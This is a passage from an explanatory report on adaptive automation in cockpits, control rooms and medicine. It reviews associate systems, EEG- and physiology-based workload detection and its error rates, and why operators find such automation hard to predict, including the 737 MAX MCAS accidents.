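These are reasons why an associate is hard to build and to get accepted, but Miller and Dorneich don't claim that any of them ended a particular programme. The list also omits the ordinary reasons military research fails to reach service, such as a contract running out before a buyer has budgeted for the next stage.

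Their paper also lists associate programmes in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, but does not give the outcome of most of them. The Canadian work produced an interface for controlling several unmanned aircraft that chose its displays according to the mission and the operator's state. O'Hara and Higgins report that, in an experiment, it reduced workload and improved awareness.

In 2006, Miller and Dorneich named the "infamous" Clippy, the animated paper clip that offered help to users of Microsoft Office, as the "most fully deployed" associate. Clippy came out of Microsoft's own research on inferring what users were trying to do. That research had little or no contact with the aviation programmes, but its goals and many of its methods were similar. Clippy annoyed people even though a wrong guess wasted only a few seconds of their time. A wrong guess in a cockpit could do much more harm.

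### Cockpits that read the crew

Associate systems mostly inferred what the pilot intended. A later line of work, called Augmented Cognition, used sensors on the body to try to detect when someone's mental capacity was falling short of the task, and adapted the system in response. Miller and Dorneich note that these projects concentrated on changing displays and rarely let the software act on the vehicle, which associate systems could do.

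The Communications Scheduler, from Dorneich's group at Honeywell, is a good example. O'Hara and Higgins describe a test in which volunteers in a simulated platoon navigated a route, counted the soldiers and civilians they saw, monitored movements, kept track of the overall situation and did arithmetic, while receiving about three messages a minute in easy periods and eight in hard ones. The system estimated each volunteer's workload from brain and heart signals. When workload was high, it let only urgent messages through on the radio and sent the rest as text to a small computer, where they could wait. When workload was low, it delivered all messages normally.

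Volunteers did better on the priority tasks with the scheduler and knew less about the low-priority ones, which the researchers considered an acceptable trade-off. But the experiment did not compare the adaptive scheduler with a static one that always diverted unimportant messages. This is a serious gap for a buyer, because a static scheduler needs no electrodes.

In civil aviation, the European Union funded A-PiMod (Applying Pilot Models for Safer Aircraft) from 2013 to 2016. The project's partners designed a cockpit that would estimate the crew's state and the risk in the situation, then suggest how to divide tasks between the two pilots and the automation. They evaluated the concept with pilots in simulators, but it remained a research prototype.

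Honeywell's crew workload manager dealt with a narrower problem, in which one pilot is overloaded while the other has time to spare. It showed each pilot an indication of the other's workload and recommended that they share tasks, but the pilots made the decision. In a published evaluation, crews with the display spent less time with their workload out of balance. The researchers set the workload through the difficulty of the tasks and displayed that level instead of measuring workload. This was a sensible way to test the display on its own, but it left out the two things that make adaptive automation difficult, sensing the pilot's state and letting the machine act on it.

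### Control rooms and refineries

Process control has the strongest case for a deployed system, although the example stretches the definition of adaptive automation. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a Power Generation Control System for normal operations such as start-up, and operators choose among three configurations. In the manual configuration, they decide and act without help. In the semi-automated configuration, the system monitors the plant and offers guidance but takes no control actions. In the automatic configuration, it carries out the actions itself, except on safety systems, where it prompts the operator to act. Reactors of this type first entered service in Japan in 1996, so some version of the system has presumably seen routine use. O'Hara and Higgins describe it from a 2007 General Electric document and do not report how operators have used it.

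The system makes one change without waiting for the operator, reverting to manual if the reactor shuts down suddenly, the turbine trips or something else abnormal happens. This transition runs in the opposite direction to the one Rouse had in mind, because it gives work back to the operators just as their workload jumps. There are good reasons for this, since the system is designed for normal operations and separate safety systems respond automatically in an emergency.

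Fallbacks of this kind are common. The autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected in much the same way. It makes more sense not to count them as adaptive automation, because they respond to the limits of the machine rather than the needs of the operator. If they counted, adaptive automation would be widespread.

Électricité de France, the French power company, built a prototype called FITNESS for its next generation of plants. Its designers thought fixed levels of automation cause trouble because the demands on operators vary, so they let operators choose in real time how much of each procedure to automate. The top-level displays showed the plant's goals and the status of its major systems. Operators could move down level by level to a single component, with the relevant procedures and automation available at each level. FITNESS ran on a plant simulator, and according to O'Hara and Higgins,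 no evaluations of it have been published.

The American company NuScale had a more pressing reason to automate. It planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with a minimum of six licensed operators, too few to run them all by hand. The design was still unfinished when O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016. The automation would carry out start-up in stages, and operators would check the result of each stage before starting the next. It would monitor the level of boron in the cooling water, which helps to control the reaction, and recommend changes that operators could accept, modify or reject. NuScale also planned for operators to do some automated tasks by hand from time to time to keep up their skills, which a rota could arrange without an adaptive system.

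Two of NuScale's planned functions start by themselves. When a reactor trips, the alarm system for that unit switches mode and silences its alarms so that operators can concentrate on the important ones. The large overview display also rearranges itself to suit the cause of the trip. O'Hara and Higgins say that all the nuclear systems they reviewed are operator-commanded, which doesn't fit these two. By the stricter definition, they are the only adaptive functions on the nuclear list. They are modest, because a plant event triggers them rather than an estimate of anyone's workload, and they change what operators see without changing who controls the reactor.

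No NuScale plant has started up yet. In 2023 the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first planned one, in Idaho, because too few buyers had signed up for its power, not because of the control room.

In the 1990s Honeywell worked on AEGIS, an associate for oil refining that would help operators of petrochemical plants deal with abnormal situations (it is unrelated to the Navy's ship-defence system of the same name). In the title of a 1996 conference paper about it, Cochran, Miller and Bullemer asked whether a Pilot's Associate could "crack crude". Ten years later, Miller and Dorneich wrote that lessons from the associate programmes, and in some cases their code and algorithms, had gone into systems for refinery operations and other fields. They did not say whether any refinery ran AEGIS.

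### Medicine

Hospitals and patients already use machines that adjust themselves many times an hour. Closed-loop insulin systems are the best-known example. The first one that the US regulator approved, in 2016, measures the wearer's glucose every five minutes and adjusts the background flow of insulin, although the wearer still has to enter meals. Some ventilators automatically lower breathing support step by step as the patient breathes better, then alert staff that the patient may be ready to come off the machine.

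These products are successful, but they adapt to the patient rather than to the operator, so they don't count as adaptive automation that made it out of the laboratory. The ventilator does the same job whether the nurse has one patient or six, just as an autopilot makes larger corrections in rough air without taking on any more of the pilot's work. Some insulin systems do leave automatic mode and prompt the wearer to take over, for instance when the glucose readings look unreliable, but this is the same kind of fallback as General Electric's.

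Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys shows that even a device of this kind can win regulatory approval and still fail in the market. It gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination, without an anaesthetist in charge of the drug. It monitored the patient's breathing, oxygen level and responses to simple prompts, and reduced or stopped the drug at signs of trouble. The US regulator approved it in 2013 over the opposition of many anaesthetists, whose work it threatened to replace. The company stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales. Its failure is little evidence about adaptive automation, since it was never meant to respond to how busy the doctor was.

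A medical equivalent of the adaptive cockpit would monitor the clinician. It might take over adjusting a drip when an anaesthetist became overloaded, and hand it back afterwards. There is no well-documented example of such a system in routine use. Researchers have estimated surgeons' workload from eye movements and heart signals, largely in simulators, but an adaptive system must also use those estimates to reassign tasks. The closest example in Miller and Dorneich's survey is a Honeywell project for monitoring elderly people at home, which centred on the person receiving care rather than the clinician.

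### How far each system got

The public record for most of these systems ends with a demonstration, so it is hard to say what stopped them. A project that ran out of money looks the same from outside as one that pilots disliked. Sedasys is the only system in the table with a documented reason for its withdrawal. "Not documented" means none of the accounts above gives a reason.

| System | Trigger | Furthest stage reached | Documented reason for stopping |
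|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Inferred pilot intent, mission state | Full simulated missions, by 1991 | Not documented |
| Associate technology in the F-22 | Not documented | Unconfirmed company claim, 2004 | Not documented |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | Inferred crew intent, which the crew could correct | Flight tests in an Apache, 1998–99 | Not documented |
| Decision aid in Apache Version 6 | Not documented | Fielded from 2021; unclear whether it is adaptive | Still in service |
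| Communications Scheduler | Brain and heart signals | Experiments in a simulated platoon | Not documented |
| A-PiMod | Estimated crew state and risk | Simulator evaluations | Not documented |
| Crew workload manager | Crew's decision, based on displayed workload | Laboratory evaluation | Not documented |
| Power Generation Control System | Operator command; returns to manual after an abnormal event | Part of a commercial reactor design, presumably in use | Not known to have stopped |
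| FITNESS | Operator command | Prototype on a plant simulator | Not documented |
| NuScale alarm and display functions | Reactor trip or other plant event | Planned in 2016; no plant running | Not stopped |
| Honeywell's AEGIS | Not documented | In development in the 1990s | Not documented |
| Closed-loop insulin | Patient's glucose level | Routine use | Still in use |
| Automated ventilator weaning | Patient's breathing | Routine use | Still in use |
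| Sedasys | Patient's breathing, oxygen level and responses | On sale, then withdrawn in 2016 | Poor sales |
| Systems that adapt to a clinician's workload | Estimated workload | Research | Not documented |

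## Can a machine tell when an operator needs help?

Adaptive automation helps only if the change comes at the right moment, so the system has to detect that moment. Most of the systems that came closest to service reacted to a reactor trip, or to what the crew seemed to be doing, rather than trying to estimate the operator's workload. The systems that did try to estimate workload stayed in laboratories and simulators.

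### What the signals show

No instrument measures workload directly. A machine has to infer it from things that tend to change with it, and all of these also change for other reasons.

The most obvious is performance, but a skilled pilot who is getting overloaded often works harder for a while and keeps the aircraft on its height, so the error shows up late. Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, while the intervals between beats become more regular. Heat, physical effort and fear affect the heart too, and it takes many beats to tell how regular the rhythm is, so the estimate describes roughly the last minute. Pupils widen slightly under mental effort, but they respond far more to light, which is awkward in an aircraft flying in and out of cloud. A camera that follows the eyes can show which instrument the pilot is looking at, though the pilot may look at a dial without taking in the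 reading. (Cameras in cars already use gaze for the easier job of checking that the driver is watching the road.)

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and responds within a fraction of a second. But the signals are only millionths of a volt, and blinking, talking or turning the head can produce bigger ones.

An adaptive system must detect the need for help quickly because, as Vogl and colleagues point out, an operator's performance in aviation can fluctuate rapidly. The usual way to reduce noise in a signal is to average it over a longer period, but the help then arrives later.

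### NASA's engagement index

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used EEG to decide when a person should steer and when a computer should. The decision depended on how strong the brain's activity was in three frequency bands. Theta is slow activity, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha runs from 8 to 13, and beta from 13 to 22. Beta tends to increase when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are drowsy or inattentive. The index that worked best was

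$$\text{engagement} = \frac{\text{beta power}}{\text{alpha power} + \text{theta power}}$$

In an invented example, a person with beta power of 6, alpha power of 8 and theta power of 4 has an index of 6/(8 + 4), or 0.5. If attention drifts and the powers change to 5, 10 and 6, the index falls to 5/(10 + 6), or about 0.31.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, a NASA-funded replication, describes how the loop ran:

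1. Electrodes at four points on the top and back of the head record the EEG while the person works on a tracking task.
2. Every two seconds, software recalculates the index over a 40-second window.
3. If the index is falling, the person gets the tracking task, or keeps it.
4. If the index is rising, the computer takes the task over, or keeps it.

This is negative feedback, because each change pushes the index back towards where it was. Pope and his co-workers also ran the loop in reverse, giving the person the task when engagement was rising. Comparing the two loops tests whether an index follows engagement. If it does, negative feedback should make control switch back and forth around a steady level, while positive feedback should produce long spells in one mode. An index that was only noise should behave much the same either way. The ratio above showed the expected difference most clearly.

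Pope's study had only six participants. Freeman tested 36 students, 12 on each of three indices, and found the same pattern for Pope's ratio but no consistent pattern for the other two. Average tracking error was also about 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07 against 12.03). The tracking data came from only 18 of the students, and only from the periods when they were steering. Freeman had no condition in which control switched on a timer, so shorter turns at the joystick, rather than the EEG, might account for the whole improvement.

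The loop also switched the task according to whether the index was rising or falling, and ignored its level. A heavily loaded person whose engagement dropped slightly would get the task back immediately. Freeman recommended trying the absolute level instead.

A bigger limitation is that engagement differs from overload. The index suits a supervisor who has stopped paying attention and needs something to do. It is less clear how the index responds when someone has too much to do. Freeman cites a study in which theta fell as a task got harder, which would raise the index. Many later studies have found that theta at the front of the head rises with mental load, which would lower it. Freeman's loop would then give an overloaded person more work, because it assigns work when the index falls.

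### Wilson and Russell's drones

The best evidence that a machine can use body signals to time its help comes from two US Air Force researchers, Wilson and Russell (2007). Their participants operated simulated uninhabited air vehicles. During the task, an artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used each operator's physiological signals to classify their workload as high or low. The aid came on when the network detected high workload.

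Wilson and Russell set the difficult version of the task either at the level that was hard for each operator or at the group's average. Operators did better with the aid than without it, and they gained more when the level was set individually. They also did better than when the same aid arrived at random times. This last comparison matters most because it isolates the value of the timing. The 2003 tracking experiment by Prinzel, Freeman and others, with yoked and random groups, had similar results.

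In related experiments for his dissertation, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, Russell reported that aiding raised mission effectiveness by 67%. This is apparently a gain over having no aid, so it reflects both the help itself and its timing, and should not all be credited to the sensors.

The advantage of individual settings is encouraging for the theory, but an air force buying such a system would have to find the right setting for each pilot and then check that it still worked a week later.

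### New people and new days

Recent work on EEG has tested this directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, compared 13 methods on three sets of recordings. First they trained each method on the earlier part of a person's recording and tested it on the end of the same recording. Then they trained it on everyone except one person and tested it on that person. Their own method came first on all three sets, with these accuracies:

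| Recordings | People | Workload levels | Same person | Unseen person | Guessing, if levels are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEW (public) | 48 | Two: rest and multitasking | 96% | 81% | 50% |
| EEGMAT (public) | 36 | Two: rest and mental arithmetic | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Air traffic controllers | 8 | Five: rest to emergency handling | 82% | 29% | 20% |

In *CDBG*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a second method from the same lead author on unseen people. It reached about 79%, 73% and 30% on what appear to be the same three datasets. Results also varied widely between people. For STEW, the figure for a person one standard deviation below the average was about 71%.

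The controllers' result is the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. The 29% probably makes the problem look harder than it is, because training used only seven people and the test had five levels, while an adaptive system only has to separate "coping" from "not coping". The two-level results probably make the problem look easier than it is, because their low level is rest. Telling a resting person from one doing sums is easier than telling a busy pilot who is coping from one who isn't.

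These programs do worse on people they have not seen because a program trained on a few people can easily learn what is distinctive about their brain activity instead of what workload looks like. Zhang and his co-workers cite evidence that two recordings of the same person doing different tasks often have more similar patterns of brain connections than recordings of two people doing the same task.

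Signals that are easier to collect do no better. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) used wearable sensors to estimate stress and effort in 21 people, testing on each person after training on the other 20. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each category, was 0.711, where guessing between two categories would give 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.135, so for some people it did little better than guessing. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) replaced the cap of electrodes with an earpiece that a pilot might wear, and separated low from high workload with just above 70% accuracy.

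EEG varies from day to day as well as from person to person. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), every method did worse on a session recorded on a different day, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.770. The task was recognizing when passengers in automated cars had noticed a danger, so the result is better evidence about EEG drift than about workload.

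Methods for estimating workload across days are usually tested on a public set of recordings made for a 2021 competition. Fifteen people did a multitasking test at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart (*DARE-EEG*, 2026). No entry reached 60% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Methods have improved since, but this was a fairly easy case, because the same young volunteers did the same task in a laboratory each time.

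*Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 systematic review, lists reasons why recordings drift between sessions. The electrodes sit in slightly different places or make better or worse contact, and the person is more tired or more practised at the task. Retuning the software at the start of each session helps, but the review warns against treating this as a neutral fix. A result that used labelled data from the new day applies to a system retuned that day. In service, such retuning would require every pilot to do easy and hard exercises in an EEG cap before each flight.

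Some published accuracies are much higher. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a 2025 review, highlights studies that reached 98% for memory, 97% for mental arithmetic and 96% for a visual task, all classed as independent of the person. These are the best of many results, and each comes from a single narrow task. When a harder memory task also puts more on the screen or needs more key presses, a program may be detecting those differences rather than the effort.

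The way researchers split their data also affects the result. *Cognitive load recognition in simulated flight missions* used ten-fold cross-validation for most of its tests, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over. If neighbouring seconds of one recording appear in both the training and test data, the test is much easier than predicting what comes next. The study also ran a harder test, training on the first two groups of tasks and testing on the third. That test left out one participant's data, although a system in a real aircraft would have to work for that pilot too.

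### Forty alerts in one shift

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alert, because overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 12 minutes of a 600-minute shift, or 2% of it, and a detector takes one reading a minute. It detects 90% of the overloaded minutes (its sensitivity) and correctly raises no alert in 95% of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, and better than the results above. The detector would raise about 11 correct alerts and 29 false ones.

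The detector gives about 11 true alerts (12 × 0.9) and about 29 false ones (588 × 0.05), so about 27% of its alerts are correct. In a laboratory experiment where half the session is difficult, about 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, which is one reason laboratory results look so promising.

A simple remedy is to wait for two positive readings in a row. If errors are independent, two false readings in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, so they occur once in 400 minutes, or about 1.5 times in the shift. Suppose the overload comes in four spells of three minutes each. The rule will rarely fire in the first minute of a spell, but it has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of firing in each of the other two. That makes about 6.5 true alerts, so about 80% of alerts are correct.

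The rule responds to an overload at least a minute late and misses about one in nine altogether. It would miss nearly every overload that lasted only a minute, and in a helicopter attack the worst may be over within a minute.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A loose electrode stays loose, and a pilot who is talking on the radio will probably still be talking a moment later. Suppose that after one false reading the next is also false half the time, instead of 5% of the time. The two-reading rule then gives 588 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 15 false alerts:

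| Detector and rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95%, one reading | 11 | 29 | 27% |
| 90% and 95%, two in a row, independent errors | 6.5 | 1.5 | about 80% |
| 90% and 95%, two in a row, lasting errors | 6.5 | 15 | about 31% |
| 77% and 77%, one reading | 9 | 135 | 6% |

When errors persist from one reading to the next, requiring a second reading adds delay but almost no information. Overlapping data make this worse. Freeman's index covered 40 seconds and was updated every two seconds, so consecutive readings shared 38 seconds of the same recording, and the second was a weak check on the first.

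The last row uses 0.770, the balanced accuracy from the different-day test, for both sensitivity and specificity. At 6%, the operator would get a false alert about every four minutes.

The harm from a false alert depends on what the alert triggers. Honeywell's Communications Scheduler only turned some radio messages into text, so a false alert caused a short delay. Taking the controls from a pilot who was coping would be more serious, and a regulator would want proof of the error rates first. A low-accuracy detector is therefore best suited to help that does little harm when it isn't needed, but it is often simpler to leave that kind of help on all the time.

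### When help hides the need for it

Detecting that the operator has recovered is even harder, because the help changes the measurement. In the helicopter example from the first section, other work makes up 60 points of the pilot's load and altitude-keeping adds 15, which puts the total above the threshold of 70. Once the machine takes over altitude-keeping, the load drops to 60 and the pilot appears to have recovered, although the situation has not improved.

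A minimum duration for each configuration slows the switching between pilot and machine but doesn't end it. Suppose the workload from the pilot's other tasks stays at 60 for 20 minutes, with a single threshold of 70 and a five-minute minimum. The machine controls the altitude for five minutes, then the pilot does for five, and the cycle repeats, so the pilot is overloaded for 10 of the 20 minutes. If the minimum applies only to the machine's turns and the system takes a reading every minute, the pilot is overloaded for about three minutes, but control changes hands seven times.

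Separate thresholds for taking a task and returning it work better. If the machine takes over the altitude task when the pilot's workload rises above 70 and returns it when workload falls below 50, it keeps the task for the full 20 minutes, as the pilot needs. This works only because the 20-point gap between the thresholds is larger than the 15 points of relief. Suppose the machine also takes over the radio, and the two tasks together add 30 points. With 45 points of other work, the pilot starts at 75, drops to 45 with help, then gets both tasks back and returns to 75. The lower threshold would have to be 40 or less to prevent this.

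A wider gap can keep jobs from a pilot who could handle them. For a very good pilot, the same two jobs might add only 10 points. With 45 points of other work, that pilot could do everything at a comfortable 55, but the machine won't return the jobs until the load falls below 40. Until then the pilot watches the machine do them, which is the problem adaptive automation was supposed to solve. Setting the gap correctly requires knowing how much each task adds to each person's load, and the estimate itself may be off by 10 points in either direction.

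Triggers based on performance have a more basic version of this problem. While altitude hold is on, the helicopter stays at its height whatever state the pilot is in, so height-keeping no longer indicates whether the pilot needs help. The unmanned-vehicle experiment avoided this by scoring a different task, noticing changes on a map. But whether a student would get the software was decided only once, partway through the mission. The good results therefore don't show whether a trigger can handle the harder half of the problem, which is when to take the software away again.

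One solution is to trigger the help with a measure that the help cannot change. Hilburn's air traffic experiment used traffic density. The number of aircraft on the radar is the same whether the decision aid is on or off, so a drop in traffic means that the work itself has eased. This kind of trigger needs no electrodes or retuning, and its errors are easier to understand. However, it does not distinguish a tired controller from a fresh one, which is the main reason for measuring the operator.

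## Why do operators find it hard to predict?

Air traffic controllers can see how many aircraft are on the radar, so an aid that switches on in heavy traffic doesn't surprise them. Feigh and colleagues give the similar example of a satellite navigation map that shows more detail when the car is moving slowly through a city. Drivers know how fast they are going, so they can tell what the map will do. But a pilot can't see a workload estimate, and so can't tell when automation that depends on it will act.

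### A fixed rule with hidden inputs

In the helicopter example from the previous section, the machine takes over altitude control when the pilot's estimated workload rises above 70 points and returns it when the estimate falls below 50. Controlling altitude adds 15 points to the pilot's workload, and the pilot's other tasks currently total 52.

If that work has been building up from 40 points, the estimate is now 67 and the pilot is still holding the altitude by hand. If it has been easing off from 60 points, the estimate passed 70 some time ago, and the machine took over and is still holding the altitude. The pilot is equally busy in both cases but gets help only in the second.

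Errors in the estimate make this worse. If the estimate can be off by 10 points in either direction, a true workload of 67 may read as anything from 57 to 77. The machine may then take over on one attack run but not on the next, identical run.

The software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result, but it looks erratic because the pilot doesn't have the inputs. Most remedies for bad timing add more inputs, which often makes the system harder to follow. The gap between the two thresholds stops control from switching back and forth, but it makes the outcome depend on what happened several minutes ago. With a minimum time in each configuration, the pilot also has to remember when the last change was. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured hybrid triggers because one measure can make up for the weaknesses of another, but to predict a hybrid trigger the pilot has to keep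 track of both.

### The objection from Billings and Woods

Billings and Woods based their 1994 criticism on experience with ordinary cockpit automation. In the passage Prinzel quotes, they wrote that automation designed around the technology had tended to reduce people's involvement in the work, which impaired their situation awareness. They considered both effects dangerous in high-risk systems. They also saw self-adapting automation, at its stage of development at the time, as a threat to pilots' authority.

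Pilots plan ahead, so their authority depends on prediction. A captain who expects to be busy in two minutes might ask the copilot to take over the radio now. Such plans are much harder to make if a machine may rearrange the tasks at any moment.

Prinzel summarizes the requirements that Billings later set out for automation in general. The operator must have authority, stay informed and be able to monitor the automation. The automation must be predictable, which airworthiness rules also require, and must monitor the operator. Each must also let the other know what it intends. Adaptive automation monitors the operator, so Billings apparently had no objection to that part of it, but he did object to automation that acts on what it finds in ways the pilot can't foresee.

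Woods described the worst cases as automation that is "strong, silent, clumsy, and difficult to direct". Strong automation acts on its own authority, and silent automation gives no feedback about what it is doing. An adaptive system is strong almost by definition, because it starts changes itself, so how well operators can predict it depends largely on whether it is also silent.

Billings and Woods were arguing by analogy, since they had no fielded adaptive system to examine. Prinzel replied that many of the same problems affect ordinary automation and should not stop research. That is a fair point about research, but it doesn't answer the objection. An ordinary autopilot mostly changes what it does after a pilot has asked for something, whereas an adaptive one also makes changes that nobody in the cockpit requested.

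### What pilots made of eight designs

In *Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck*, Dorneich, Rogers and colleagues (2016) looked for the features that make adaptive systems risky. They described the parts such a system can have, mainly its triggers and the changes that follow, and used this framework to identify where problems might arise. They then drew up storyboards for eight representative systems and had pilots evaluate them.

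In the analysis, the risk of a trigger depended mainly on how complex it was and how transparent to the crew. The risks and benefits of the change it triggered depended on the level of the task and on whether the system took control of something or only altered the displayed information. This fits the earlier point that the harm from a false alert depends on what the alert triggers.

When the rules were simple and obvious, the pilots did not seem to distinguish adaptive automation from normal automation. They saw more risk once the triggers became so complex and opaque that the system's behaviour seemed non-deterministic, which could happen even if the design was not random.

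The pilots judged storyboards rather than flying with the systems, so the study measured how risky the designs seemed, not how many errors they caused. A pilot might get used to an opaque trigger after a month, or might be confused in bad weather by one that had seemed obvious. Perceived risk still matters for adoption because airlines and air forces listen to their pilots.

The result also suggests one reason the list of fielded systems is so short. If people see an adaptive function with a simple trigger as ordinary automation, they won't count it as a success for adaptive automation. The functions they do recognize as adaptive will tend to be the ones that worry pilots.

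### Losing track of who is doing what

Pilots already face a version of this problem. An autopilot has many modes, and the same control can do different things depending on the mode. A mode error happens when someone gives an instruction that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

Prinzel's list of accidents, taken from Billings, includes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought a mode error was among the most likely explanations. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate.

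After a two-year review of airline flight decks, the US aviation regulator concluded in 1996 that highly automated aircraft often surprise pilots. David Learmount, who reported on the review, wrote that these aircraft sometimes left pilots "dangerously confused" and that the regulator could not find a single solution.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) showed that the problem persisted. It analysed accidents, major incidents, pilots' incident reports and observations from routine flights. Mode selection errors were common enough to have their own category, alongside errors in programming the flight computer.

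Automation sometimes changes mode without a command at that moment. As an airliner nears its assigned altitude, for example, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off. When researchers asked pilots which mode transitions they found complex, pilots of several aircraft types named those involved in moving to a new altitude and levelling there. The transitions that pilots called complex also scored high on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a rule. These findings support the storyboard study with evidence from real aircraft. O'Hara and Higgins also cite Mosier and colleagues (2013), who found that operators monitor mode transitions poorly and often don't know that one has happened.

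Adaptive automation creates what could be called a configuration error, in which the operator acts as though the tasks were divided one way when they are divided another. O'Hara and Higgins warn of such an error, in which operators don't know what a change means for their own responsibilities. For example, a helicopter pilot reading a threat display might miss the tone signaling that control of the altitude has returned to the pilot. The pilot would then believe that the machine was holding the altitude when nobody was. If the pilot instead missed a handover to the machine, both would try to control the altitude and work against each other.

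The number of possible configurations doubles with each task that can belong to either the pilot or the machine, so three tasks give 8 configurations and five give 32. Rogers (2011), in *Guidelines for mitigating pilot errors in use of flight deck automation*, repeats existing guidance that designers should keep the number of modes low because more modes mean more errors. O'Hara and Higgins also suspect that there can be too many configurations, but found no research on how many is too many.

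Rogers, of Honeywell, also helped write the storyboard study, and both he and Woods sat on the 2013 working group. Because these sources share contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

According to the working group's report, the airline accident rate was then the lowest it had ever been, in significant part because of the automated systems. Although this automation sometimes surprised pilots, airlines kept it because it was extremely useful. Unpredictability alone therefore can't explain why adaptive automation has rarely been deployed. It is decisive only when the benefits are small or uncertain, as they mostly are in the experiments.

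### Workload after a switch

Operators need some effort to adjust even to a change they notice and understand. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 participants working on a NASA simulation that combines several cockpit-like tasks. Workload, measured by participants' own ratings and objective indicators, stayed raised for a while after a task passed between manual and automatic control.

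This may help explain why frequent switching hurt performance in some of the earlier experiments, while switching every ten minutes did not. With ten minutes between changes, any extra effort had perhaps faded long before the next change.

Suppose that each transition adds 10 points of workload for 30 seconds (the numbers are invented). The helicopter pilot is at 75 points when the machine takes over altitude control, which removes 15. For the first 30 seconds the pilot is at 70 instead of 60, and so gets only a third of the relief. Handing control back adds another 10 points for 30 seconds. Together the two transitions add 2 × 10 × 30 = 600 point-seconds, and the machine has to control the altitude for 40 seconds to offset them (15 × 40 = 600).

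In combat, an overload may not last that long. Researchers would have to measure how large the effect is and how long it lasts to set a sensible minimum time for each configuration, and O'Hara and Higgins found no research that gives such a minimum.

A brief increase in workload after each change in automation is consistent with the experiments in which adaptive automation lowered workload overall. Those experiments mostly relied on ratings of a whole session or condition, which would barely reflect a brief increase. The increase matters because adaptive automation is designed to make changes when the operator's workload is already high.

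### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of automation that acted on a condition hidden from its crew. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS followed a fixed rule, acting when a sensor showed a steep angle, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. But it used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and Boeing did not explain the system in the pilots' manual.

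On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Its crew cut power to the stabilizer motor but later restored it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing that a rule exists is evidently not enough if a crew must recognize its effects within seconds, amid other alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond had not simulated all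 the alerts that came with a failed sensor.

MCAS is only partly comparable to adaptive automation. It did not estimate anyone's workload, and Boeing did not design it to relieve a busy pilot or to hand tasks back and forth. The accidents required a bad sensor reading and software with enough power over the tail to overcome the crew. O'Hara and Higgins cite Inagaki and Sheridan's distinction between a machine that does what people can't do or have failed to do, which they may accept, and one that prevents them from doing what they want, which they may resist. Altitude hold for an overloaded helicopter pilot would be the first kind, while MCAS worked against the crew.

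Both systems rely on a measurement that the crew can't easily check. With better documentation, the Lion Air crew would have known the rule. But a pilot in an adaptive cockpit could know the rule and still not know whether the workload estimate was 68 or 72.

### Making the changes easier to follow

According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, automation surprises operators mainly because they have a poor mental model of how it works or lack information about its current state. These problems need different remedies, and the usual proposals for adaptive automation address one or the other.

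Training can improve operators' mental model of the automation. O'Hara and Higgins point out that crews can practise each configuration if designers fix them in advance, though with 32 configurations this would take a long time. Operators may also learn how the system works by using it. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improved operators' understanding of the automation, possibly because they had seen it at several levels. This is the best evidence against the claim that operators find adaptive automation hard to predict, but it comes mostly from short experiments with simple systems, so it is weak evidence about a rare combination of conditions that a pilot meets once in five years. Training also can't tell pilots what the workload reading is when they have no way to see it.

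Announcing every change with a tone or message could supply the missing information, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own, because pilots still miss autopilot mode transitions even though airliners display the modes. O'Hara and Higgins recommend alerts that distract the operator as little as possible, and Rogers notes that more alerts compete for pilots' attention and erode the "quiet, dark cockpit", in which nothing lights up unless it needs attention.

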